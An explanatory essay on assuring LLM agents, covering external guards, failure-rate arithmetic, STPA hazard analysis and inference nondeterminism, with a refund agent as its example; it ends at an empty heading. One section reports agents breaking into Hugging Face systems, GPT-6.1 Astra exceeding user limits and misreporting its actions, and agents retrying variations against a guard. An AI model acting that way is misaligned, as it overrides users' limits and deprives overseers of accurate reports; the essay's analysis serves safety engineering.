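A guard's value depends on where it gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, mostly with self-driving cars in mind. In a car, the AI builds a picture of its surroundings from sensor data, then decides what to do. If the guard uses the same picture and a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard will approve a course that hits the pedestrian.

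The refund agent also builds a picture, from emails and order records. The main designs translate as follows:

| Design | Refund version | Can engineers assure the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | The agent pays customers directly | No |
| Guard that relies on the AI's picture | A program checks the order number and amount that the agent reports | No, because the agent may have misread them |
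| Guard with a separate AI picture | A second model reads the email and records for itself | No, though it may catch many mistakes |
| Conventional guard with its own data | A program looks up the order and the card | Yes, for whatever the program checks |
| AI guard and conventional guard together | The second model objects first, and the program has the final say | Yes, for whatever the program checks |
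| Several conventional guards | Different rules apply to cards, gift cards and subscriptions | Yes, if a reliable program chooses the rules |

Safeguards inside the language model, such as an instruction never to pay strangers, resemble the second design. The same model reads the email and applies the instruction, so one misreading can make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal safeguards can help but see no way to assure that they will. They ask developers of language models to provide connections that let other companies attach external guards.

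None of these designs works if the agent can bypass the guard. If the refund agent has the password to the payment system, it can make payments that the guard never reviews. The guard should hold the password instead, so that every payment has to pass through it.

Sometimes an AI's output is easy to check even though it was hard to produce. For example, a conventional tool can test whether a delivery schedule puts one driver in two places at once. Bloomfield and Rushby would let a language model produce such work freely and send it back with an error report until it passes. This method catches only the errors the tool tests for, so a schedule that passes every check could still send a driver down a closed road.

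### What a guard adds to the failure rate

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one action out of 100, and its guard fails to catch a dangerous action one time in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

or 10⁻⁵, which is five nines per action. As with redundant aircraft parts, though, the multiplication is valid only if the guard's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes.

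Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, and 1,000 of them are dangerous mistakes. The guard has a blind spot on 100 of the 100,000 actions, meaning that it would let each of those through even if it were dangerous. If the blind spots are unrelated to the mistakes, about one of the 1,000 mistakes will fall on a blind spot and get through.

| Blind spots that fall on the agent's mistakes | Dangerous actions that get through | Rate |
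|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 of 100 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ |
| All 100 | 100 | 10⁻³ |

In the worst case, the system is 100 times more dangerous than the multiplication indicates. This is plausible if the agent and guard read the same emails, because an email that confuses one may well confuse the other. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication "simplistic" and say that no feasible test can establish full independence, though tests can reveal signs of dependence.

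A conventional guard is attractive because it may fail less often than the agent and because its failures have different causes. The payment program will go wrong if somebody entered the wrong card in the order records, but a strangely worded email has no effect on it. Their failures can still be linked, for example if the agent can edit the records that the guard consults, so the retailer should give the agent read-only access to them.

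The tester also has to measure the guard's miss rate on the dangerous mistakes that the agent really makes. A guard that catches 999 out of 1,000 dangerous actions invented by its developers may do much worse on these. Multiplying this miss rate by the agent's rate of dangerous mistakes gives the rate at which such mistakes get past the guard, whether or not the guard's failures are independent of the agent's.

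### Three layers with different jobs

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need independence. They divide the checks into three layers according to when the information they need becomes available. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents, offer them water and leave them alone during rest periods.

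- **The user layer** checks the plan before the robot moves. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
- **The operational layer** checks the current situation. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- **The functional layer** checks movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path.

Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The functional layer guarantees no collisions, assuming the robot is operating in conditions its designers allowed for. The operational layer guarantees those conditions, assuming the plan is acceptable, and the user layer guarantees that the plan is acceptable. Different teams can therefore verify the layers separately, with different methods.

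If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

The probability that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the layers' separate failure probabilities, as with the steps of a run. So if three layers each work 99.9% of the time, all three work at once at least 99.7% of the time, however their failures are related.

The total is lower than the figure for any single layer because each layer addresses a different danger. The functional layer can prevent a collision, but it can't detect that the resident should be resting. A guard against the agent's mistakes can add nines because harm requires both the agent and the guard to fail. Here, the failure of any one layer is enough to cause harm. For the three layers together to reach five nines, each could fail only about once in 300,000 runs.

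The bound also depends on the size of the three probabilities and how well they can be estimated. Bensalem and colleagues give an example in which layers at 95%, 90% and 92% together guarantee only 77%. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate such figures for language-model agents, partly because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones. They present the formulas as a target for certification.

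One of their other formulas, which adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, is meant to give a better minimum but actually gives a maximum. In their example it yields 83.0%, while their exact calculation from the same failure rates yields 82.6%. The simple bound is correct and doesn't depend on this formula.

The title's claim that three layers are required is also stronger than the argument behind it. Bensalem and colleagues define safety as three conditions that people can check only at three successive times, so the need for three stages follows from their definition. This suits a robot, but for a refund agent the second and third stages may amount to a single check of the order records just before payment. The practical advice still applies, because checking only the plan will miss a refund that a colleague issued five minutes ago.

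### The cost of false alarms

A guard that blocked every action would be perfectly safe, and Bensalem and colleagues admit that their framework does not rule one out. TR 5469 warns that if the limits around an AI component are too simple and too tight, the component behaves like the limiter and there is no point in using AI.

Suppose the guard from the earlier example also blocks 2% of safe actions. Of 100,000 actions, 99,000 are safe, so it stops 1,980 of them by mistake, along with 999 dangerous ones, and about two-thirds of its alarms are false. If a typical run contains 20 safe actions, about a third of runs will be interrupted by at least one false alarm. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything.

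Supporters of guards can reply that reviewing only the blocked actions is still much cheaper than reviewing every action. At $2 each, reviewing the 2,979 blocked actions would cost about $6,000, compared with $200,000 for all 100,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby would also add a middle layer, as in a nuclear plant. A second AI system could notice a doubtful refund early and ask the customer for the order number, so the conventional guard would seldom have to block anything. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance because the guard is still there if that layer fails. They also suggest several guards, each for a narrow situation, since a rule written only for gift cards can be more precise than one that covers every kind of payment.

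Some evidence suggests that a guard can make an agent safer with little loss of useful work. Bensalem and colleagues cite VeriGuard, a system that checks an agent's actions against formally verified rules. In tests, it blocked nearly all attacks without greatly reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. Those tests involved deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often such a guard would interfere with ordinary work.

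### Harm that only a reader can recognise

Many of the harms an agent could cause come from what it writes. One wrong sentence from an agent that answers medical questions can injure someone, and checks on account numbers or valve limits will not catch it. A safeguard would have to evaluate the meaning of the sentence, and the obvious way to build one is with another language model.

Such a guard has many of the same weaknesses as the agent. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12% of the requests that were outside their assigned job. When the testers disguised the requests, the figure rose to 71%. A second model may still catch many mistakes, especially if it comes from a different developer. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share some mistakes, and only testing can show how many.

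The engineers' best reply is to change the job so that the guard no longer has to understand language. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus. On ordinary streets, both the bus and its guard need AI to recognise pedestrians, but on its own fenced track the bus needs much less, and a conventional guard can protect it.

A retailer can do the same by narrowing the agent's permissions:

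- The agent sees only the records of the customer who has logged in, so it has nobody else's data to disclose.
- It can refund up to $100 without approval, which limits the cost of any one mistake.
- It can issue no more than $5,000 of refunds a day, which limits the cost of a mistake that it repeats.

Ordinary access controls can enforce all three. The first replaces the five-nines limit on disclosing another customer's data, which was the hardest target to verify. Bensalem and colleagues include similar limits in their operational layer, which sets the tools an agent may use and the number of steps it may take before a person or an automated check reviews its progress.

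Narrow permissions make the agent less useful as well as less dangerous. People buy general-purpose agents because they can handle unexpected work, and an agent that may touch only one record and spend $100 will have to hand much of that work to staff. Permissions also don't help much with the medical agent, because its whole job is to write sentences that patients will act on. Even if its developers restricted it to quoting approved leaflets, it could still quote the wrong one.

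### When stopping is not safe

A guard that blocks an action needs a safe state to fall back on, and many agent tasks have no obvious one. If a guard stops an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, some records may be in both databases and some in neither.

Engineers can often create a safe state by making actions reversible or delaying the point at which they take effect:

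| Task | Safe state that engineers can create | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Moving records | Keep the old database running until the new one passes its checks | Staff must enter changes twice in the meantime |
| Deleting files | Move them to a folder that empties after 30 days | Some data must legally disappear at once |
| Changing software | Test the change on a copy before customers see it | The copy may differ from the real system |
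| Sending email | Hold each message for ten minutes | Nobody can recall a message after that |
| Paying a refund | Hold the payment and ask a member of staff | The customer waits |

Databases have long used the same idea for payments. They treat a debit and the matching credit as one transaction, so either both happen or neither does. An agent that works through such transactions can stop at any moment without money going missing.

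Delaying an action, such as holding an email for ten minutes, helps only if a person or program checks it for mistakes during that time. Some effects also can't be reversed. Bensalem and colleagues argue that checks on what an agent is authorised to do must come before it acts, because correcting a harmful action afterwards may not restore the original situation.

The hardest cases are those in which doing nothing is dangerous. If a guard stops an agent that answers emergency calls, the caller gets no help. The system therefore needs a backup that can take over, such as a human operator or a fixed list of questions that ends with sending an ambulance. The backup can be slower and less capable than the agent, but it has to be ready whenever the guard intervenes. If the agent handles 10,000 calls a day and the guard stops it on 2% of them, the operators must be able to take 200 calls a day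 at short notice, and far more on days when something unusual makes the guard intervene more often.

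## The view that reliability is the wrong target for safety

Suppose an agent answers emergency calls, and a guard stops it and transfers a caller to a human operator, as the guard's engineers intended. The telephone system puts transferred calls at the back of the queue, as its engineers intended, and the caller waits ten minutes for an ambulance. The guard, the telephone system and the operator all worked correctly, so making any of them more reliable would not have helped.

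Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* calls this kind of event a component interaction accident. Every part meets its requirements, but the combination is dangerous, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson thinks such accidents are becoming more common because software lets engineers build systems too complex for anyone to foresee every interaction. She concludes that engineers who want safety should look for hazards rather than failures.

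### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and gave off gas.

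Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, the plant's exhaust gas system, to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protection system had worked as its designers specified, so a more reliable one would also have closed the outlet.

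The operators had made things worse by adding heat. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson treats this as a control problem. Any controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the process it controls (its "process model"), and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safety limits, not by the probability and severity of failures. Calculated probabilities can also be badly wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) mentions an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

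Leveson accepts that broken components cause accidents, and her account of software only partly fits language models. She argues that ordinary software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation they had misjudged. But when the refund agent misreads a policy, nobody intended the result. Unreliability is a source of danger in agents, even if removing it would not be enough to make them safe.

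### Hazard analysis for a refund agent

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to their causes.

Analysts first list the losses. For the refund agent, these might be money paid out wrongly, refunds that customers never receive, and the disclosure of private data. Then they name the hazards, which are states of the system that its designers can control and that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that the system has paid out more for an order than the customer spent. A dishonest customer does not count as a hazard, because the retailer has no control over people's honesty. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the system must never pay out more for an order than the customer spent.

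The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A manager sets the refund policy, the agent applies it and sends payment commands, and the payment system carries them out. Confirmations, order records and complaints flow back.

Analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous:

| Type of unsafe command | Example for the refund agent |
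|---|---|
| Missing when the situation requires it | The agent doesn't refund a customer who returned a faulty heater |
| Given when it should not be | The agent refunds an order that a colleague has already refunded |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the returned goods arrive |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps issuing a monthly credit after the problem is over |

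Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could arise. Suppose the agent sends a refund and the confirmation takes longer than usual. The agent concludes that the refund failed and, following its instructions for failed payments, sends it again. Both commands are valid, so the payment system carries them out. Even a guard that checks the order records would approve the second refund if the records change only when the confirmation arrives. The customer gets the money twice, although no component has failed. The remedy is to give each refund a unique number so that the payment system can ignore repeats.

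STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts record an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, and they don't argue about how likely the worst case is.

STPA is well established in aviation, defence and the car industry, but few good studies compare it with older methods. The best, according to Leveson, is a study of a fertiliser plant in which two expert teams worked without knowing that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. One team used HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, which looks for deviations from normal operation. It recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that contributed to the fire. A single plant is weak evidence that STPA is better, and one of the researchers was John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, according to MIT's list of publications.

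### What counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent

Analysts can examine every command available to the refund agent because there are few, but they cannot do this for an agent that can browse the web and write and run its own programs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's framework to help safety practitioners look for AI-specific causes, but no such guide can list everything a general-purpose agent might do.

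The same lack of limits makes failures hard to count. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that developers have not defined the operating conditions of general-purpose models, and that the number of possible uses makes their risk intractable to evaluate. In her view, nobody can quantify these models' failures the way engineers quantify those of control systems or large online services.

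How often an agent makes harmful mistakes depends on its operating conditions, including its mix of tasks. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one out of 10,000 refund requests and in one out of 100 requests to reorganise a company's files. If 99% of its tasks are refunds and the rest are file reorganisations, it makes about two harmful mistakes in 10,000 tasks. If only half are refunds, the same agent makes about 50, a rate about 25 times higher.

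It can also be unclear which runs to count as failures. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With the user's permission, the agent moves the meeting, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals the reason. The calendar and email tools work properly, and a test that checked only the new meeting time would record a success.

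Doshi and colleagues use STPA to derive a rule that emails must not contain details private to anyone but the recipient. A program outside the agent would enforce the rule by reading labels such as "private" on each piece of data. They checked a formal model of this design and found no way for private data to leak once the rules were in place. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program. They deliberately chose a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose one.

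Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each use of a model, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. For a defined use, such as handling refunds, people can agree on what counts as a failure and measure how often it happens. Her objection is therefore strongest against a single failure rate for a general-purpose agent.

Even a well-defined task can leave out the people the system affects. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to software that predicts crime. Engineers can try to remove the bias from its predictions, but police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next version. Dobbe would include the police and the source of the data in the analysis, because measuring the model alone cannot reveal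 this loop.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a failure rate

An agent can also cause harm through the way it pursues its task. In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a test. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, observes that the agents had pursued their goals in ways a human would not, rather than making a mistake. He would consider a colleague unreasonable for doing the same.

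OpenAI encountered a milder form of this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Evaluators who counted only finished tasks might have seen the improvement and missed these problems.

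A failure rate can describe part of this behaviour. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, so OpenAI had some way of scoring it. Outsiders can't tell whether the model overstepped its limits in one run out of ten or one out of 10,000, because the press accounts give neither the scores nor the names of the evaluations.

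Even an accurate rate could mislead a company that wants to predict what will happen in service. An agent that makes a chance error has no particular reason to repeat it after a guard blocks it, but an agent that is determined to finish its task may look for another way. Suppose a guard misses one forbidden action in 1,000, and the agent tries 500 variations in one run. If the guard's misses are independent, the probability that at least one variation gets through is

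1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The danger is greater still if the agent learns from its blocked attempts.

Inaccurate reports from the agent also give the user a false process model. A user who believes that the agent has changed nothing has no reason to check for damage. The retailer would undercount violations if it relied on the agent's own reports, so it needs logs from the payment system and other tools. These problems can arise even if the agent does not intend to deceive. An inaccurate report of a long run may be an ordinary error, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether this one was an error or deception.

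### The reply from those who count failures

Once testers have specified a violation, such as using a forbidden tool, they can count how often an agent commits it without knowing why. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Such a comparison depends on rates, as does the compliance metric that Rabanser and colleagues use.

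The same institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A count like this is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

After a hazard analysis, the retailer also needs failure rates to decide which problems to fix first on a limited budget. Suppose a double payment and a currency error each cost $50, but the agent pays twice in one request out of 1,000 and gets the currency wrong in one out of a million. With 30,000 requests a month, double payments would cost an average of $1,500 a month and currency errors $1.50, so the retailer should fix double payments first. Leveson and Thomas rank hazards by the losses they lead to, so they would rank these two equally.

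Some of the critics use likelihoods themselves. Khlaaf's risk index multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity, although she considers determining that probability for AI an open problem. Doshi and colleagues let developers adjust their rules to fit the severity and likelihood of the risks they will accept.

The critics' arguments are also stronger against relying on a single success rate than against the safety standards. The standards already account for the severity of harm, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction.

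Reliability can also improve safety indirectly. A reliability engineer writing for Reliamag agrees with Leveson that a reliable system can be unsafe. But over more than 30 years, the engineer has found that reliable operations are safer than unreliable ones, partly because they have fewer unexpected stops. The Moerdijk explosion gives this some support because it happened while the reactor was being restarted, although the stop before it was planned.

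### Where the two sides agree

Neither side accepts uptime or a high task completion rate as proof of safety. Both need someone to write down what the agent must not do, whether they then count violations or block them.

They can also agree that safety controls have to be reliable. Once the retailer has used STPA to establish that the payment system must ignore repeated refunds, it needs to know how often the system fails to do so. It could then set a target number of nines for each control that enforces a constraint found through STPA.

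They still differ over how reassuring a low rate of known violations is. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents built their own message board. Testers might not have thought to list that as a forbidden action, and an STPA team that considered only the agents' expected commands could have missed it too. Testers can add each surprise to the list afterwards, which Leveson calls "fly-fix-fly". She wants more emphasis on preventing the first accident, because a single one can now do so much damage.

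## Whether variation between runs is the obstacle

An agent can stay within its limits in one run and break them in the next, even on the same task. Engineers disagree about whether this alone rules agents out of safety-critical work.

Di Miscio and Saracino, two engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, say in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (2026) that a lack of reproducibility conflicts with what ISO 26262 expects of safety-critical activities. They still use a language model to look for errors in software requirements. Their rule is that the model may be non-deterministic but its governance should not be. Conventional code fetches the documents and stores the results, and the model can't change a requirement.

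The software company Codethink, by contrast, argues in *Safety of Software-Intensive Systems from First Principles* (2021) that complex software such as Linux is already non-deterministic on a multicore processor, but that engineers can establish a level of confidence in its behaviour over many operations. According to Codethink (2025), the assessment company exida has since validated Codethink's safety argument for a version of Linux up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. This is only a loose precedent for agents, because engineers can read Linux's code. In the mailing-list exchange *Deterministic or not?* (2024), Ladkin says that sufficiently simple software can be deterministic, but that he doesn't know whether it is reasonable to expect this of safety-related systems in general.

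Both sides therefore accept some variation in a system. They disagree about whether safety may depend on the part that varies.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

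p(token) = e^(score/T) / (sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens)

Suppose the refund agent scores "approve" at 3 and "deny" at 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. It picks "approve" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the server takes the token with the highest score.

Anthropic warned users of its API in 2025 that results would vary even at temperature 0, which ought to make the output deterministic. The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

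Such a difference can change a decision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The score for "deny" is 0.502, and the score for "approve" is the sum of 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and −0.500. The exact sum is 0.508.

| Order of addition | Steps | Score for "approve" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00; adding 0.004 gives 1.00 again; subtracting 0.500 gives 0.500 | 0.500 | "deny" |
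| In two pairs | 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00; 0.004 − 0.500 gives −0.496; together they give 0.504 | 0.504 | "approve" |

The token the model produced then becomes part of its input, so the agent calls the payment tool after "approve" and writes the customer a refusal after "deny".

Real chips keep more digits while adding, so rounding rarely changes which token the model picks. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when it does. A small Llama model answered 350 requests one at a time, then again in batches of varying size, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched right after it.

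Agents are more prone to variation between runs than chatbots because they generate more tokens per run. If rounding flips one token in 10,000, a 512-token answer has a 5% chance of containing a flip, while a run of 50,000 tokens has a 99% chance. Many flips are harmless, though, because two runs can differ in wording and still lead to the same decision.

The order of addition changes with server load. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the fastest way to split up the sums for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two cores share one request's sum by adding it in pairs, but with four requests each core adds whole sums from start to finish. In the example above, the customer would get a refund when the server was quiet and a refusal when it was busy. Parallel work alone doesn't explain the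 variation, though it is commonly blamed because the many cores of a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip and got identical results every time.

Thinking Machines Lab also asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

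The information the agent reads can change as well, such as when an order's status moves from "in transit" to "delivered" or somebody edits a web page. FINOS's *Non-deterministic behaviour*, an entry in a risk catalogue for the finance industry, gives the example of a system that may cite different regulations for the same question, depending on which documents its search returns. Some of this variation is desirable. For example, the right decision on a refund may change once the parcel arrives.

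Finally, the company that hosts the model can change it or its servers. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, first published in 2023, says that OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which may alter outputs. New versions of a model can also have different default settings. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify a reasoning effort level ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 but runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5.

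### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of server load by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order is slower because it can't suit every batch size. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own deterministic version.

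Determinism can also slow generation for users who don't need it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server processed 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, then recalculates them in a fixed order for the requests that need determinism. If the two versions differ, the system goes back to the last matching token. It never had to do this for more than half of the requests.

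Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant. They process each new prompt alone, then pad every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. In one test with 32 requests, producing the next token took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with padding.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes, but users have to switch them on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its feature as beta, tested on open models from about 15 families, and warns that it may reduce performance. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) found that none of the small models it tested gave batch-invariant results with the first version of vLLM's feature, so a buyer should test it on its own machines. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and memory cache must also behave consistently, because they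 determine what the kernels receive.

Companies that rent a model have less control. Anthropic returns an error if a user of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets the temperature to anything but the default. OpenAI introduced a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but promised only its best effort to make answers repeatable. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that the company is phasing out the setting in its older interface and doesn't offer it in the newer one. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers commonly vary even when the seed and the server configuration are the same.

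### Bugs, tests and disputes

Determinism makes faults much easier to find. If the refund agent pays a customer twice, an engineer who can replay the run can watch the mistake happen, change one thing and see whether the mistake recurs. Without replay, a clean second run doesn't show whether the change worked or the mistake just happened not to recur.

Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything, have the same difficulty. Suppose a retailer has 200 test cases and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. At least one case will fail in 87% of test rounds, even if nobody has changed anything. Engineers can repeat each case many times and compare pass rates, but that costs more. Variation also makes models harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which hosted models' scores on a task differed by up to 70% between repeated runs, even with settings meant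 to be deterministic.

To replay an agent's run exactly, the retailer has to keep much more than the seed:

| What has to stay the same | How the retailer can keep it |
|---|---|
| Random draws | Record the seed |
| Order of addition | Use a deterministic serving mode |
| Chips, serving software and number format | Keep the old setup, since a new one may round differently |
| Emails, order records and web pages | Record everything the agent read |
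| Model | Keep a copy, which is possible only with a model that anyone can download |

The last row describes a serious problem for users of hosted models. Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A retailer that had spent a year testing an agent on that model had two months to move to another and could not replay old runs afterwards.

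For audits, a complete record matters more than the ability to replay a run. If a customer disputes a refused refund, the log shows what the agent read and did, even if nobody can reproduce the run. With replay, the auditor can also test, for example, whether the agent would have approved the refund if the customer had a different name.

### Deterministic software also fails at random

Making the refund agent deterministic would not by itself reduce its mistakes. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and the agent gets each hard request wrong half the time, for an overall failure rate of 5%. If the retailer holds the random draws constant, the agent will get about half of the hard requests wrong every time and the rest right every time, so it will still fail on about 5% of requests.

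Determinism makes the agent's mistakes repeatable, which helps if the same request comes in again. But it guarantees the same answer only for identical input, and customers seldom send the same email twice. If one customer writes "The heater arrived broken" and another writes "Heater was broken when it came", a deterministic agent may approve one refund and refuse the other. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task lowered accuracy by as much as a third for some agents.

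Conventional software also fails at random in practice, as Ladkin and Littlewood argue, because nobody knows when the next input that it mishandles will arrive. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turn this into a formula. If p is the probability that the program mishandles the next input, and p stays constant, then

P(at least one failure in n inputs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

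If a refund agent only just meets the retailer's five-nines limit on disclosing another customer's data, it has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of at least one leak in a month of 30,000 requests. The calculation is the same whether the randomness comes from the customers' emails or from the model's sampling. Safety engineers who accept a failure probability for a deterministic program therefore can't reject one for an agent merely because the agent samples at random. They can still object that nobody has measured the probability well enough.

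Determinism does affect how failures cluster. Suppose 1,000 customers forward the same automatic message from a courier, and the agents receive no other text. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 customers get the wrong answer. If the agents are deterministic and there is a 5% chance that they mishandle this message, the expected number is also 50, but either all 1,000 decisions are wrong or none are. The retailer would probably notice 1,000 identical mistakes sooner than 50 scattered ones, but by then it might have paid for all of them.

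Dishonest customers can exploit both agents that vary between runs and deterministic ones. If an agent randomly approves one in 100 fraudulent requests, somebody who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating a failed request doesn't work against a deterministic agent, but a wording that succeeds once will succeed every time. A limit on the number of requests per order helps against repetition, and a guard that checks the order records helps against both kinds of fraud.

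### When variation is useful

Retrying a failed task, the case that pass@k measures, works only if a new attempt can turn out differently. A deterministic agent given the same input would make the same mistake again. A majority vote over several answers also helps only if the answers can differ.

A deterministic system can still produce varied answers. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the answer to a prompt varies with the seed but is always the same for a given seed. An agent can therefore make five different attempts at a task, and an engineer can reproduce all five later.

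Variation can also expose decisions that are nearly a toss-up. At temperature 1, an agent that gives "approve" a 51% chance and "deny" 49% will contradict itself within a few runs. At temperature 0, it approves every time and passes the test, although a small software update could reverse the decision. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in general, on the grounds that the spread of a model's answers is valuable. Safety testers need only sample widely when looking for weak points and fix the seed when investigating one.

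### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could give the same real requests to an agent in ordinary service and in deterministic service, grade every decision and record how much harm the mistakes did. With about 31,000 requests, they would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 5.5%. Comparing the rates of rarer mistakes would take many more requests. If the rates were the same, unstable arithmetic would be a problem for testing and debugging but not a direct cause of harm. If ordinary service caused more dangerous mistakes, the retailer would have a safety reason to pay for determinism.

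An assessor could not use the experiment to decide how many failures are acceptable. *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a mailing-list message, describes statistical tests of a Linux-based emergency braking system, from which researchers estimated the probability of a software-related failure at 1.42 × 10⁻⁴. They could not say whether this was good enough, because the safety standards gave no value to compare it with. Standards committees could resolve that part of the dispute by setting a maximum failure rate for software whose behaviour varies, or by stating that no measured rate will make it acceptable.

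## Whether repeating and voting can remove errors

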